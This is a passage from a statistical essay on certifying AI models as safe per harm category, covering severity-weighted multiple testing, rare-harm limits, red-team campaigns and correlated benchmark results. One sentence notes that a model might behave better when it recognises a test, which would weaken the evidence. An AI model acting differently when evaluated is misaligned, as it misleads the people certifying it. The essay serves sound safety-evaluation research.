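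Severity can also affect the limit, the number of prompts or the order of the tests. These choices have very different costs. For a clean sheet, the number of prompts is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{L}.$$

The number of clean prompts needed depends on the logarithm of the error level, so making that level ten times stricter, from 5% to 0.5%, raises the number by a factor of about 1.8, from 299 to 528. Making the limit ten times stricter, from 1% to 0.1%, raises it by a factor of about ten, from 299 to 2,995.

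The cheaper change buys something different. The columns on the right show how often a model would pass, depending on its true weapons rate:

| Limit and error level | Prompts | Violations allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5% | 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 22% | 74% |
| 1%, 0.5% | 528 | 0 | 0.5% | 7% | 59% |
| 0.1%, 5% | 2,995 | 0 | Almost never | Less than once in a million | 5.0% |
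| 1%, 5% | 2,995 | 20 | 3.5% | 92% | Almost always |

A stricter error level gives more confidence that the rate is below 1%, while a stricter limit requires the rate itself to be lower. Suppose a developer thinks it would be a disaster for a model to give usable weapons instructions in response to one in 200 requests for them. Then a 1% limit is too high, and no error level can correct it, because the test would correctly declare a model with a 0.5% rate safe.

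The last row shows what happens if the tester responds to severity only by collecting more data. With 2,995 prompts and the old limit, the model with a 0.5% rate passes 92% of the time instead of 22%. Passing it more often is correct, since it is within the limit, but this adds no protection against weapons harms. Extra prompts help with severity when the tester uses them to support a stricter limit or error level.

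If harm is proportional to severity times violation rate, the tester can set the limits so that this product is the same in every category. If the limit for hate is 1%, the limit for weapons is a sixth of that, or 0.167%. Certifying weapons then takes 1,796 prompts with no violations. The 600 prompts in the example are far too few, since even with no violations the p-value would be 0.37.

Changing only the testing order is the least effective way to account for severity. If the tester puts weapons first in a fixed sequence, it is tested at the full 5%, the most lenient level available. Li and Guo point out that when the weights are extremely uneven, the weighted Holm procedure roughly becomes a fixed sequence ordered by weight. If the tester used severities as testing weights and weapons had a severity of 1,000, weapons would start at 4.98%.

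Order becomes useful when the tester combines it with a strict level. For example, the tester could test weapons first at 0.83% and stop if the model fails. If the model passes, the tester applies Holm's procedure to the other three categories at the full 5%. This is a valid closed test. When the model is unsafe on weapons, it must pass the weapons test before it can get any false certificate, and the chance of that is at most 0.83%. When it is safe on weapons, Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false certificate in the other categories to 5%. Such a gate makes sense for a certifier who doesn't want to issue any certificate to a model that might help build weapons, but less sense for the bank, which would lose its fraud certificate because of one weapons violation.

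Severity therefore belongs in the limit first, because the limit is where someone says how much harm is tolerable. A stricter error level is a sensible addition, and it is cheap. (For some harms the tolerable rate is too low for any practical number of prompts, and the tester needs other kinds of evidence.)

### Weights in the procedure and weights in the error rate

Some of the confusion about severity arises because statisticians use the word "weight" for two different things. Holm's weights from 1979 belong to the procedure. A larger weight makes a hypothesis easier to reject, but the family-wise error rate that the procedure controls doesn't contain the weights. In the 1997 paper that is the source of the alternative version of Holm's procedure, Benjamini and Hochberg also consider weights in the error rate itself, which determine how much each false rejection counts. Severity is naturally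 a weight of this second kind.

Maurer, Bretz and Xun (2023), in *Optimal test Procedures for Multiple Hypotheses Controlling the Familywise Expected Loss*, develop an error rate of this sort. Each false rejection has a loss $\ell_i$, and the losses add up to 1. In a safety suite, the expected loss would be

$$\sum_{i \in T} \ell_i \, P(\text{certify } i),$$

and the tester would have to keep it at or below $\alpha$ whatever the true violation rates are. With the severities of the example, the losses are 0.1 for hate, 0.1 for fraud, 0.2 for self-harm and 0.6 for weapons.

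Their main example is a cancer drug tested in two separate groups of patients. If the drug works in neither group but the trial wrongly finds a benefit in one, only that group receives a useless treatment. They argue that the family-wise error rate is too strict here because it treats this mistake as no better than being wrong about both groups. The same argument applies to a bank that reads only the fraud entry on a certificate and isn't harmed by a mistake in the hate entry.

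Controlling the expected loss is a weaker requirement than controlling the family-wise error rate. The total loss can't exceed 1 and is zero unless at least one certificate is false, so any procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% does the same for the expected loss. The reverse isn't true. A tester who runs all four tests at 5% with no correction has an expected loss of at most $0.05 \times (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.05$. But if all four categories are unsafe and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 18.5%.

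An expected-loss budget doesn't guarantee a strict weapons test either. A tester could allocate the whole budget to weapons and test that category at 8.3%, since $0.6 \times 0.083$ is about 0.05. Allocating it all to hate instead would allow a test at 50%, which would make the hate certificate nearly worthless.

Maurer and colleagues choose among the permitted rules by maximising the expected gain from correct rejections. Among rules that test each hypothesis separately, the best one requires stronger evidence where the loss is large compared with the gain. They recommend setting gains and losses in the same proportions, so that a larger group of patients counts for more in both. If the tests are also equally powerful, severity cancels out and every hypothesis gets the same significance level. That is reasonable for patients, because a larger group benefits more from a good drug and suffers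 more from a useless one, but it is harder to defend for weapons. Wrongly certifying a model that helps people build weapons could be catastrophic, while correctly certifying a safe one is probably not six times as useful as a correct certificate for fraud. If the gains are set equal instead, the more severe category gets the stricter test.

The best rules found for two equal groups also let the tests affect each other. They reject both hypotheses when both p-values are moderately small, even if neither is small enough by itself. Rejecting both this way raised the expected gain from 0.769 to 0.821. In a safety suite, these rules would have the same drawback as uncapped recycling, because a good result on hate could make the weapons test easier to pass.

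Benjamini, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Discussion on “Optimal test procedures for multiple hypotheses”*, warn that the expected-loss criterion is a modified version of the error rate for single comparisons and doesn't address the concerns of multiple testing. This objection is decisive for a published list of certificates, because a developer can pick the best entries to advertise. A capped closed test keeps the 5% limit on the chance of any false certificate and adds a limit for each category based on its severity.

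### How splitting categories moves the weights

Weights also depend on how the suite divides harms into categories. Suppose a tester uses inverse-severity weights and splits hate into five categories, such as racism and sexism, with a weight of 1 each. The starting level for weapons drops from 0.3125% to 0.125%, although nothing about weapons has changed. A result of 600 clean prompts, which has a p-value of 0.24%, no longer passes at the starting level. If the tester has also capped weapons at that level, recycling can't help, and weapons needs 666 clean prompts to pass.

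Splitting the severe category has the opposite effect. If chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons become four categories with a weight of 1/6 each, each starts at a level of 0.26%, for a total of 1.05%. The tester then accepts up to about 3.4 times the original risk of falsely certifying at least one weapons category. Merging hate and fraud into one category with a weight of 1 raises the starting level for weapons from 0.3125% to 0.5%.

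A developer who helps choose the categories can therefore shift error level without changing the severities. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) studies a similar problem in benchmarks that combine many tasks, where near-copies of a task can give one subject too much influence. It proposes that similar items, or "clones", share weight, so that adding copies doesn't automatically add influence. Such a method needs a measure of how similar two items are, and that measure would also be open to dispute.

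With a dozen harm categories, the tester can get most of the benefit by assigning weights to broad harms first. If the four kinds of weapon split the original 0.3125% equally, each gets 0.078% and needs 712 clean prompts. Alternatively, the tester can keep weapons as a single entry and certify it only if all four kinds pass at 0.3125%. The all-must-pass argument covers this rule, so the level doesn't need to be divided and each kind needs only 574 clean prompts. A cap of 5% divided by severity is safer than one copied from the starting levels, because it doesn't depend on how many other categories the suite has.

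### Who sets the weights, and when

Whoever sets the weights must do so before seeing the results. Suppose four independent categories are all unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. A developer who sees the p-values first can put all the weight on the smallest one and test it at the full 5%. The chance of a false certificate is then 18.5%, the same as with no correction, even though the procedure would look properly weighted in the report.

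The same data can sometimes be used both to order the tests and to run them. Westfall, Kropf and Finos (2004), in *Weighted FWE-controlling methods in high-dimensional situations*, describe a way to do this without further correction. It works for normally distributed measurements because the statistics that set the order don't indicate which p-values will be small by chance. It doesn't work for a count of violations, because the count contains all the information the data provide about the violation rate, leaving nothing separate to set the order. A safety tester can instead base the order on results from an earlier model or a separate pilot sample.

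In drug trials, Spiers and colleagues have the sponsor's clinical, commercial and regulatory staff agree on what each claim is worth. This suits a company planning its own trial, and the regulator still sets the error level. It works badly for severity, because the people who would suffer the harm have no part in the decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, who judged users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A developer can reasonably choose which categories to seek certificates for, but the limits and caps for severe harms should come from someone with less to gain from a pass.

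Asking the public wouldn't produce a single answer either. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries on the severity of 66 kinds of harmful Facebook post. No two countries ranked them in the same order. The highest and lowest rankings for posts depicting self-injury were 45 places apart. Countries agreed much more about the worst and the mildest content than about the middle, so public surveys may be more useful for identifying the few categories that need special treatment than for setting twelve separate severities.

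### What published severity scales rest on

Dividing by severity requires scores with meaningful ratios, but most published scales at best rank harms by severity. In the review by Yu and colleagues, most of the benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity base them on their creators' judgement or on labels from language models, or give no reason for them.

Two recent benchmarks use language models to score severity. *CAPSafe* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that act in physical environments can recognise hazards, averages two models' ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The models ranked the hazards almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94, and people agreed with the ordering in 93.3% of 30 pairs. Both checks concern only which hazard is worse, so they give no evidence that a hazard scored 8 is twice as bad as one scored 4. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take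 both images and text, has a single language model score harm from 0 to 10. Lethal and catastrophic consequences share the range from 7 to 10, so the scores for a death and a disaster can differ by at most three points.

Scales with written definitions are easier to check but have the same problem with ratios. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a seven-point scale for the harm a chatbot's advice could do to the user. Death and complete financial ruin score 7, and serious injury and bankruptcy score 6. Used as weights, these scores would make death about 17% worse than a serious injury. A medical study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), avoids this problem by using World Health Organization classes, which run from no harm to death and have no numbers attached. When two clinicians disagreed, the study used the more severe class, which is also a sensible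 default for a safety test.

The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues has the most ambitious scale, with five levels across ten kinds of harm. "Catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They took the definitions from the best existing frameworks they could find, but acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. A permanent authoritarian takeover, which they count as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

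The average scores show how much such a scale can compress differences between risks. The experts' five most severe risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49 and false information 3.44, although the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 21.0% for the first and 12.8% for the second. A tester who divided by these averages would give the two categories almost the same error level. The scores also describe the total harm from each risk over five years, including how often it occurs, while the test requires the severity of one violation.

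Jiang and colleagues measured the compression directly. They asked the same people to rate how upsetting each post was on a five-point scale and to name sums of money for fining the author and removing the post. Among Americans, images of child exploitation came out 1.88 times as severe as clickbait on the five-point scale and almost 15 times as severe in money. In a suite with just these two categories, inverse weights would give child exploitation a starting level of 1.74% with the first ratio and 0.32% with the second. With 600 prompts and a limit of 1%, the category could pass at its starting level with one violation under the first ratio, but with none under the second.

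Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue for using only the order of severity instead of precise numbers. They cite evidence that curators of a public database of AI incidents often give the same incident different severity ratings because they have incomplete information. An order is enough to require that the weapons category never has a looser limit or error level than the hate category, but it doesn't determine how much stricter the weapons test should be.

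Someone has to judge the distances between severity levels explicitly. In a small demonstration benchmark about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues took four action levels from an established clinical assessment and used expert judgement to convert them from 0, 1, 2 and 3 into severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The most urgent level therefore counts ten times as much as the mildest level above zero, instead of three times. Other experts might choose different numbers, but they could see where they disagreed.

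A rough severity score may be good enough for setting an error level. If the tester caps the error level for weapons at 5% divided by its severity, any whole-number severity from 3 to 20 leads to the same decision with 600 prompts. Provided that the other categories pass, the model is certified if it has no weapons violations and is not certified if it has one. The limit on the rate of harmful responses is much more sensitive to the score. If the tester divides the 1% limit by severity, the number of clean prompts needed for weapons at the 5% error level rises from 898 for a severity of 3 to 5,990 for a severity of 20. It is therefore better to set the weapons limit by deciding what rate of harmful responses is tolerable than to calculate it from a severity score.

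## Severe harms too rare for a test suite to rule out

Suppose the tolerable violation rate for weapons is one response in 100,000. Certifying the category at the 5% level then takes 299,572 prompts with no violations. With the example suite's 600 prompts, even a model with no violations gets a p-value of 0.994 and can't pass.

### The most a clean result can prove

Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is dangerous, on a fixed testing budget, the "evidential ceiling" of a test. The calculation compares an elevated violation rate $p$ with an acceptable rate $rp$. Kaur mostly uses $r = 0.5$, a halving of the rate, which is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The strongest evidence of safety that $n$ prompts can give is a clean sheet, and its likelihood ratio is

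$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}.$$

The tester multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by this number. A value of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Kaur's worked example has 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark called AdvBench. The next table converts the likelihood ratios into probabilities for a tester who starts out thinking that the elevated rate and half that rate are equally likely:

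| Elevated rate | Chance of a clean sheet at that rate | Probability of the elevated rate after a clean sheet | After one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 21.3% | 35.2% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 43.5% | 60.7% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 49.3% | 66.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 49.9% | 66.6% |

At 1%, a clean sheet is strong evidence. At one in 100,000, it moves the tester from 50% to 49.9%.

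Kaur emphasises that, for an elevated rate of 1%, finding no violations provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. This is less striking than it sounds, because both results favour the acceptable rate. In 520 prompts, a model at 1% would produce about five violations and a model at the acceptable 0.5% would produce between two and three, so a single violation favours the lower rate. Kaur also notes that one violation is evidence of danger only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%.

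To cut the odds to a fraction $\tau$ of their starting value, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p)/(1-rp)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p(1-r)}.$$

Halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts if the harm rate is 1% and 138,629 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most a tester could run. With $r = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the formula gives a boundary of about 1.4 in 100,000, below which even a benchmark of that size cannot halve the odds.

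Halving the odds is a weak requirement. Kaur derives the proper $\tau$ as one divided by the product of the prior odds and how many times as bad an unsafe release is as a needless delay. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad needs $\tau = 0.01$. With the same 100,000 prompts, that raises the boundary to about 9.2 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons category falls below the boundary, since the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

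### The audit of eight suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight published suites, using only each suite's number of prompts and a set of assumed violation rates. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to certify a limit of 1%. The largest has 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

The suites do worse at comparing models. If one model has a violation rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9% with XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% with SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). It is 18.7% with HarmBench (400 prompts) and 22.6% with AdvBench. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

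The suites at the two ends of this range don't measure harmful responses, as Kaur acknowledges. The 250 prompts from XSTest are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is also too generous for certifying each category, because it treats a whole suite as one sample. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts spread over six kinds of harm, or about 52 each. Finding no harmful responses on 52 prompts only shows that the rate is below about 5.6%.

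### Weight of evidence and false certification

The binomial test computes the probability that a model with a failure rate at the limit, $p$, would pass all $n$ prompts. Kaur's ratio divides that probability by the probability that an acceptable model, with failure rate $r$, would also pass them all. If the acceptable model never fails, $r = 0$ and the likelihood ratio becomes $(1-p)^n$, which is the binomial p-value. Both methods then require 299 prompts for a rate of 1% and a threshold of 0.05.

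With $r = 0.5$, Kaur's criterion requires 595 prompts for the same threshold. A model with a 0.5% violation rate would complete 299 prompts without a violation only 22% of the time, so that result is unlikely at either rate. If the two rates are considered equally likely beforehand, there is still an 18% probability after such a result that the rate is 1%, even though the chance of a false certification is below 5%.

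A model with a violation rate of 1.4 in 100,000 would produce no violations on 100,000 prompts about 25% of the time, so a result that just meets Kaur's weakest standard falls far short of a certificate at the 5% level. With 100,000 prompts, the tests in a closed procedure can support a limit on the violation rate no lower than about 3 in 100,000.

### What one untestable category does to the others

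Statisticians call a hypothesis untestable when even the most extreme possible result would have a p-value above the threshold, a term that *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) explains for searches through large datasets. If the weapons limit in the example suite is one in 100,000, weapons is untestable. Suppose that it had no violations and that the other three categories keep their original results and limits:

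| Decision rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All-must-pass | No model can pass |
| Fixed sequence, weapons first | No certificates |
| Fixed sequence, weapons last | Hate, fraud, self-harm |
| Holm, equal weights | Hate, fraud, self-harm |
| Holm, severity weights | Hate, fraud |
| Holm, severity weights, weapons left out | Hate, fraud, self-harm |

Under the all-must-pass rule, no model can be declared safe, which is correct because nobody has shown that the weapons rate is below its limit. But good and bad models then get the same result. A fixed sequence that starts with weapons can never certify any category.

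Under Holm's procedure, weapons makes other categories harder to declare safe because its share of the error level is never passed on to them. With severity weights, weapons still has three quarters of the 5% when only self-harm is left to test alongside it. Self-harm is then tested at 1.25%, which is below its p-value of 0.0170, so it can't be declared safe. Equal weights reduce this effect, but it grows with the number of untestable categories. If four of AILuminate's twelve categories were untestable, the last of the other eight would be tested at 1% instead of 5%, and could pass with at most two violations in 1,000 prompts instead of four.

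The tester can recover this error level by leaving the untestable category out of the family. Tarone proposed the idea in 1990, and Hommel and Krummenauer later built it into Holm's procedure, as *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) describes. Leaving the category out does not increase the risk of a false certificate, because the category could never have passed. The smallest possible p-value depends only on the limit and the number of prompts, so the tester can exclude the category before seeing any results. The certificate then has to list weapons as not certified, or readers may assume that the category passed.

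A single violation can still flag an untestable category. If the limit is one violation per 100,000 prompts, one violation in 600 prompts has a p-value of 0.006 under the null hypothesis that the model is safe in that category.

### Accepting a higher limit

The simplest remedy is to raise the limit until the available prompts are enough to test it. With 1,000 weapons prompts and no harmful responses, the lowest limit a tester can certify at the 5% level is about 0.3%, or one response in 334. Raising the limit makes every decision rule usable again, but gives up the protection the original limit was meant to provide.

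Aviation engineers faced this choice decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. At that rate, testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

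In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall their early objection to regulators who demanded a tiny failure rate and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted a weaker method of certification. They thought a less stringent requirement was more honest, provided that people treated it as a political decision about acceptable risk. The same applies to a weapons limit. A tester who can run only 1,000 prompts may report that the rate is below 0.3%, but shouldn't be the one to decide that 0.3% is tolerable.

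Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since that depends on how much testing someone can pay for. Kaur's figure of 100,000 prompts is likewise an assumption about budgets. Finding no failures in the roughly 700,000 conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* would support an upper limit of about 0.43 failures per 100,000 conversations. But these were mostly ordinary conversations, so the result would limit the failure rate per conversation, not per request for a weapon. OpenAI's researchers concede that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

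### Harder attacks instead of more prompts

Testers can also make each trial more informative. Kaur replaces the two violation rates with $q_1$, the chance that an attack succeeds against a dangerous model, and $q_0$, its chance of success against an acceptable one. If a skilled red team would succeed 90% of the time against the first and 10% against the second, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no violations to do the same at an elevated rate of 0.1%. A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough if the attack succeeds almost as often against acceptable ones. With rates of 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns cut the odds by less than a factor of eight. These rates are illustrative.

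The unit of evidence here is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial.

The weapons category can then return to the closed test with a different null hypothesis, for example that at least half of such campaigns would succeed. If five independent campaigns all fail, the tester can reject it at the 5% level, since $0.5^5 = 0.031$. But knowing that fewer than half would succeed is little reassurance when one success would be a disaster. Showing that fewer than 10% would succeed takes 29 campaigns, all of which must fail, and showing fewer than 1% takes 299. The tester gives up the claim about one response in 100,000 for a claim about determined attackers, which may matter more for weapons.

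Kaur's method also needs an estimate of $q_1$ from a model known to have the dangerous ability, and $q_0$ is even harder to measure. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the estimate of $q_1$ will be too high, and a failed campaign will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Can cleverer sampling move the boundary?

Both of Kaur's main assumptions, approximately independent trials and a fixed scoring rule, need checking. Similar prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones, which raises the boundary. A model that adopts one strategy as soon as it detects a test would also raise it, because further prompts would mostly reveal the same strategy again. In either case, Kaur's conclusion overstates what benchmarks can show.

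A stricter judge, which also counts partial help with a weapon as a violation, raises the measured rate and can bring a category back above the boundary. But certifying that less than 1% of responses give partial or full help shows only that less than 1% give full help. To show that full help occurs in less than one in 100,000 responses, the tester would also need evidence that at most one in a thousand of the violations this judge counts is full help.

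Nobody seems to have published a reply to Kaur yet, but there are rival methods for estimating rare failures. Kaur says that the boundary would move if adaptive methods needed fewer trials than the inverse of the violation rate implies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version $q$ of the original model $p_{\text{target}}$. They sample $k$ responses $x_i$ from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much more or less likely the original was to produce it:

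$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which a clean-sheet certificate takes 29,956 prompts.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful response to one fixed query, while a certificate covers a whole category of prompts. In their experiments, harmless-looking rewording could greatly change that probability. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate was about one in 8 million, but for one paraphrase it was 28%. A tester would therefore still need many different prompts to learn about the category, and would also need access to the model's weights.

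*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the original model instead of building an unsafe version. It pauses the model during generation, copies the unfinished responses that look most likely to turn harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the responses' weights to match. On a story prompt with a toxic-response rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best variant was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

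Liu and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, but that isn't enough to certify a model as safe. When they grouped the unfinished responses at random, the method was still unbiased, yet 91.2% of runs returned an estimate of zero. A tester who certified the model whenever the estimate was zero would wrongly certify it in about nine runs in ten. Even the best version returned zero in 2.9% of runs, and the method of Angell and colleagues returned zero in 10.9% of runs on the same prompt.

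Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found the same collapse to zero in small models with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best estimator depended on how heavily guessing too low was weighted against guessing too high. Guessing too low is the more dangerous error in certification, so a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable.

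Extrapolation has a similar weakness. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. When extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for planning, but a tenfold error could make a risk of one in 10,000 look like one in 100,000. Across the paper's tests of worst-case risk, 34% of the forecasts were too low.

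These methods therefore weaken but do not overturn Kaur's conclusion for developers, who can inspect their own models. They are better suited to finding dangerous prompts than to ruling them out, because none of them yet supplies the p-value with a guaranteed error rate that a closed test needs.

### Evidence that is not a failure count

A developer can use more than one safeguard, such as a filter that screens requests before they reach the model. If the filter misses fewer than one weapons request in 100, the model mishandles fewer than one in 1,000, and their failures are independent, the combined failure rate is below one in 100,000. Testing the safeguards separately takes 299 prompts without a failure for the filter and 2,995 for the model, about 3,300 in total, while testing them together would take about 300,000. The error rate stays at 5% by the all-must-pass argument.

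The saving comes entirely from assuming independence. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption for aircraft that run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. They concluded that experiments can't justify the assumption at such low failure rates, because checking it would take as much testing as the programs were meant to save. Independence is especially doubtful here, since a disguised request that gets past the filter may well get past the model too.

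Other evidence concerns what a model can do. Engineers collect such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that a safety case's conclusion must be about the outcome, not just about whether the developer used the best available tests.

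*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the "inability" argument, that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. This can replace a question about rare events with one about common events. For example, a few dozen tasks may be enough to show that a model regularly fails at the easier steps required to build a weapon. The argument depends on those steps being necessary and on the testers having tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

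If the weapons decision relies on such arguments, its error rate is no longer known. Littlewood and Strigini would still express the remaining doubt as a probability. They found that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but these often still fall several orders of magnitude short of what the most critical systems need.

A developer can require both a pass on every testable category and a convincing safety case for weapons before releasing a model. The 5% guarantee then covers only the testable categories. If experts think there is a 10% chance that the weapons safety case is wrong, a stricter test for hate or fraud does not reduce that chance.

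## What correlation between harm categories does to the guarantee

The error guarantee depends only on sampling dependence, which is the dependence between one model's category results over repeated draws of prompts, responses and judgements. The best-known correlations between safety scores are across-model correlations, meaning that models that score well in one category tend to score well in another. For example, a model that refuses to help with fraud usually refuses to write hate speech too. That pattern alone does not mean that twelve harm categories need less correction than twelve unrelated tests would.

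### How scores vary across models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. This gave each model one ability score per benchmark. Among the 134 models with complete results, three underlying factors explained 77% of the variance in these scores, while one factor explained only 47%.

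Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with a benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Truthfulness formed a separate factor almost unrelated to how strictly models refuse.

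Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found something closer to a single factor. They tested 61 model configurations on harmful prompts in ten languages, covering 18 kinds of harm. The strongest factor was 7.4 times as large as the next, well above their cut-off of 3 for treating safety as one dimension. On another multilingual dataset the ratio was 3.3, which they call borderline.

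HarmBench may not measure a single tendency even on its own. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 AI models on its prompts. A three-factor model, with factors for direct requests, requests with added context and requests for copyrighted text, predicted held-out results better than any one-factor model.

The number of factors evidently varies with the prompts and the models. That matters for ranking models or shortening a benchmark, but a tester cannot use any of these findings to work out how to correct for multiple tests of one model.

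### Why these correlations don't enter the test

The error guarantee applies to one model with fixed violation rates and limits how often the tester would draw a misleading set of results. It is therefore about chance errors in the results, rather than whether models with high violation rates in one harm category tend to have high rates in another. Similarly, students who are good at mathematics tend to be good at physics, but a student's lucky guesses in the mathematics exam don't make lucky guesses in the physics exam more likely.

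The two kinds of correlation can be separated mathematically. Let $X_s$ and $X_t$ be the observed shares of violations in two categories, and let $\theta_s$ and $\theta_t$ be the true rates. If someone picks a model at random and then tests it,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_s, X_t) = E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(X_s, X_t \mid \text{model})\big] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_s, \theta_t).$$

The last term is large when the same models are good in both categories. It is zero once the tester has fixed the model, because the model's rates no longer vary. The term before it is the average sampling dependence, which is zero if every model's category results are independent.

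Suppose every model has the same violation rate for hate as for fraud, so the rates are perfectly correlated across models. A tester takes one model with a rate of exactly 1% in both categories and draws 600 separate prompts for each. The model has a 1.7% chance of passing each test. If the responses and labels are also independent, passing the hate test by luck doesn't change the model's chance of passing the fraud test, and it passes both only 0.03% of the time.

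Zhang, Patel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation in which one factor determined how safe each model was. With one response per prompt, the main component recovered only 24% of the variance, because random variation in the responses hid the factor. With ten responses per prompt it recovered 73%, and with thirty, more than 85%. The share rose because averaging over more responses reduced the noise but preserved the common factor in the models' underlying rates.

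In their real data, they also measured the correlation that remained after removing each model's overall safety and each prompt's difficulty. It averaged 0.004 between prompts from different harm categories. This evidence is indirect because they still calculated the correlation across models, but it shows no sign of a strong link between categories beyond the models' general safety.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model and prompt for their main analysis. A tester can't get the joint distribution of one model's results under the null hypothesis from correlations in such data. The tester would have to test the same model many times with new prompts, or derive the distribution from how the suite draws and labels its prompts.

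### What makes one model's results depend on each other

Shared prompts are the most obvious cause of correlation between harm categories. The multilingual dataset tags some prompts with several harms, so a question about selling drugs to children falls under both child abuse and substance abuse. Suppose two categories of 600 prompts have 60 prompts in common, and a violation on any shared prompt counts in both. If the categories have equal violation rates, the correlation between their violation counts is 0.1. The correlation is 1 if they share every prompt and every label.

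Attack templates can create dependence even when the requests differ. A template is a wrapper, such as a role-play scenario, that a tester puts around a harmful request. Suppose a tester draws 600 templates at random and uses each once in every category. If one template in ten works, and a working template succeeds on one request in ten, the average violation rate is 1% and the correlation between two categories is about 0.09. A draw with few working templates makes the model look safer in every category at once. (Using the same template repeatedly within a category also distorts that category's own p-value.)

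A single response can violate several policies. AILuminate avoids counting it twice by assigning each violation to the category of its prompt. If the tester instead labels every response for every harm, a scam that insults an ethnic group raises the counts for both fraud and hate. If the judge must choose one label per response, the counts are negatively correlated, because a violation counted under fraud can't also count under hate. With violation rates of 1% in both categories, the correlation is only about −0.01.

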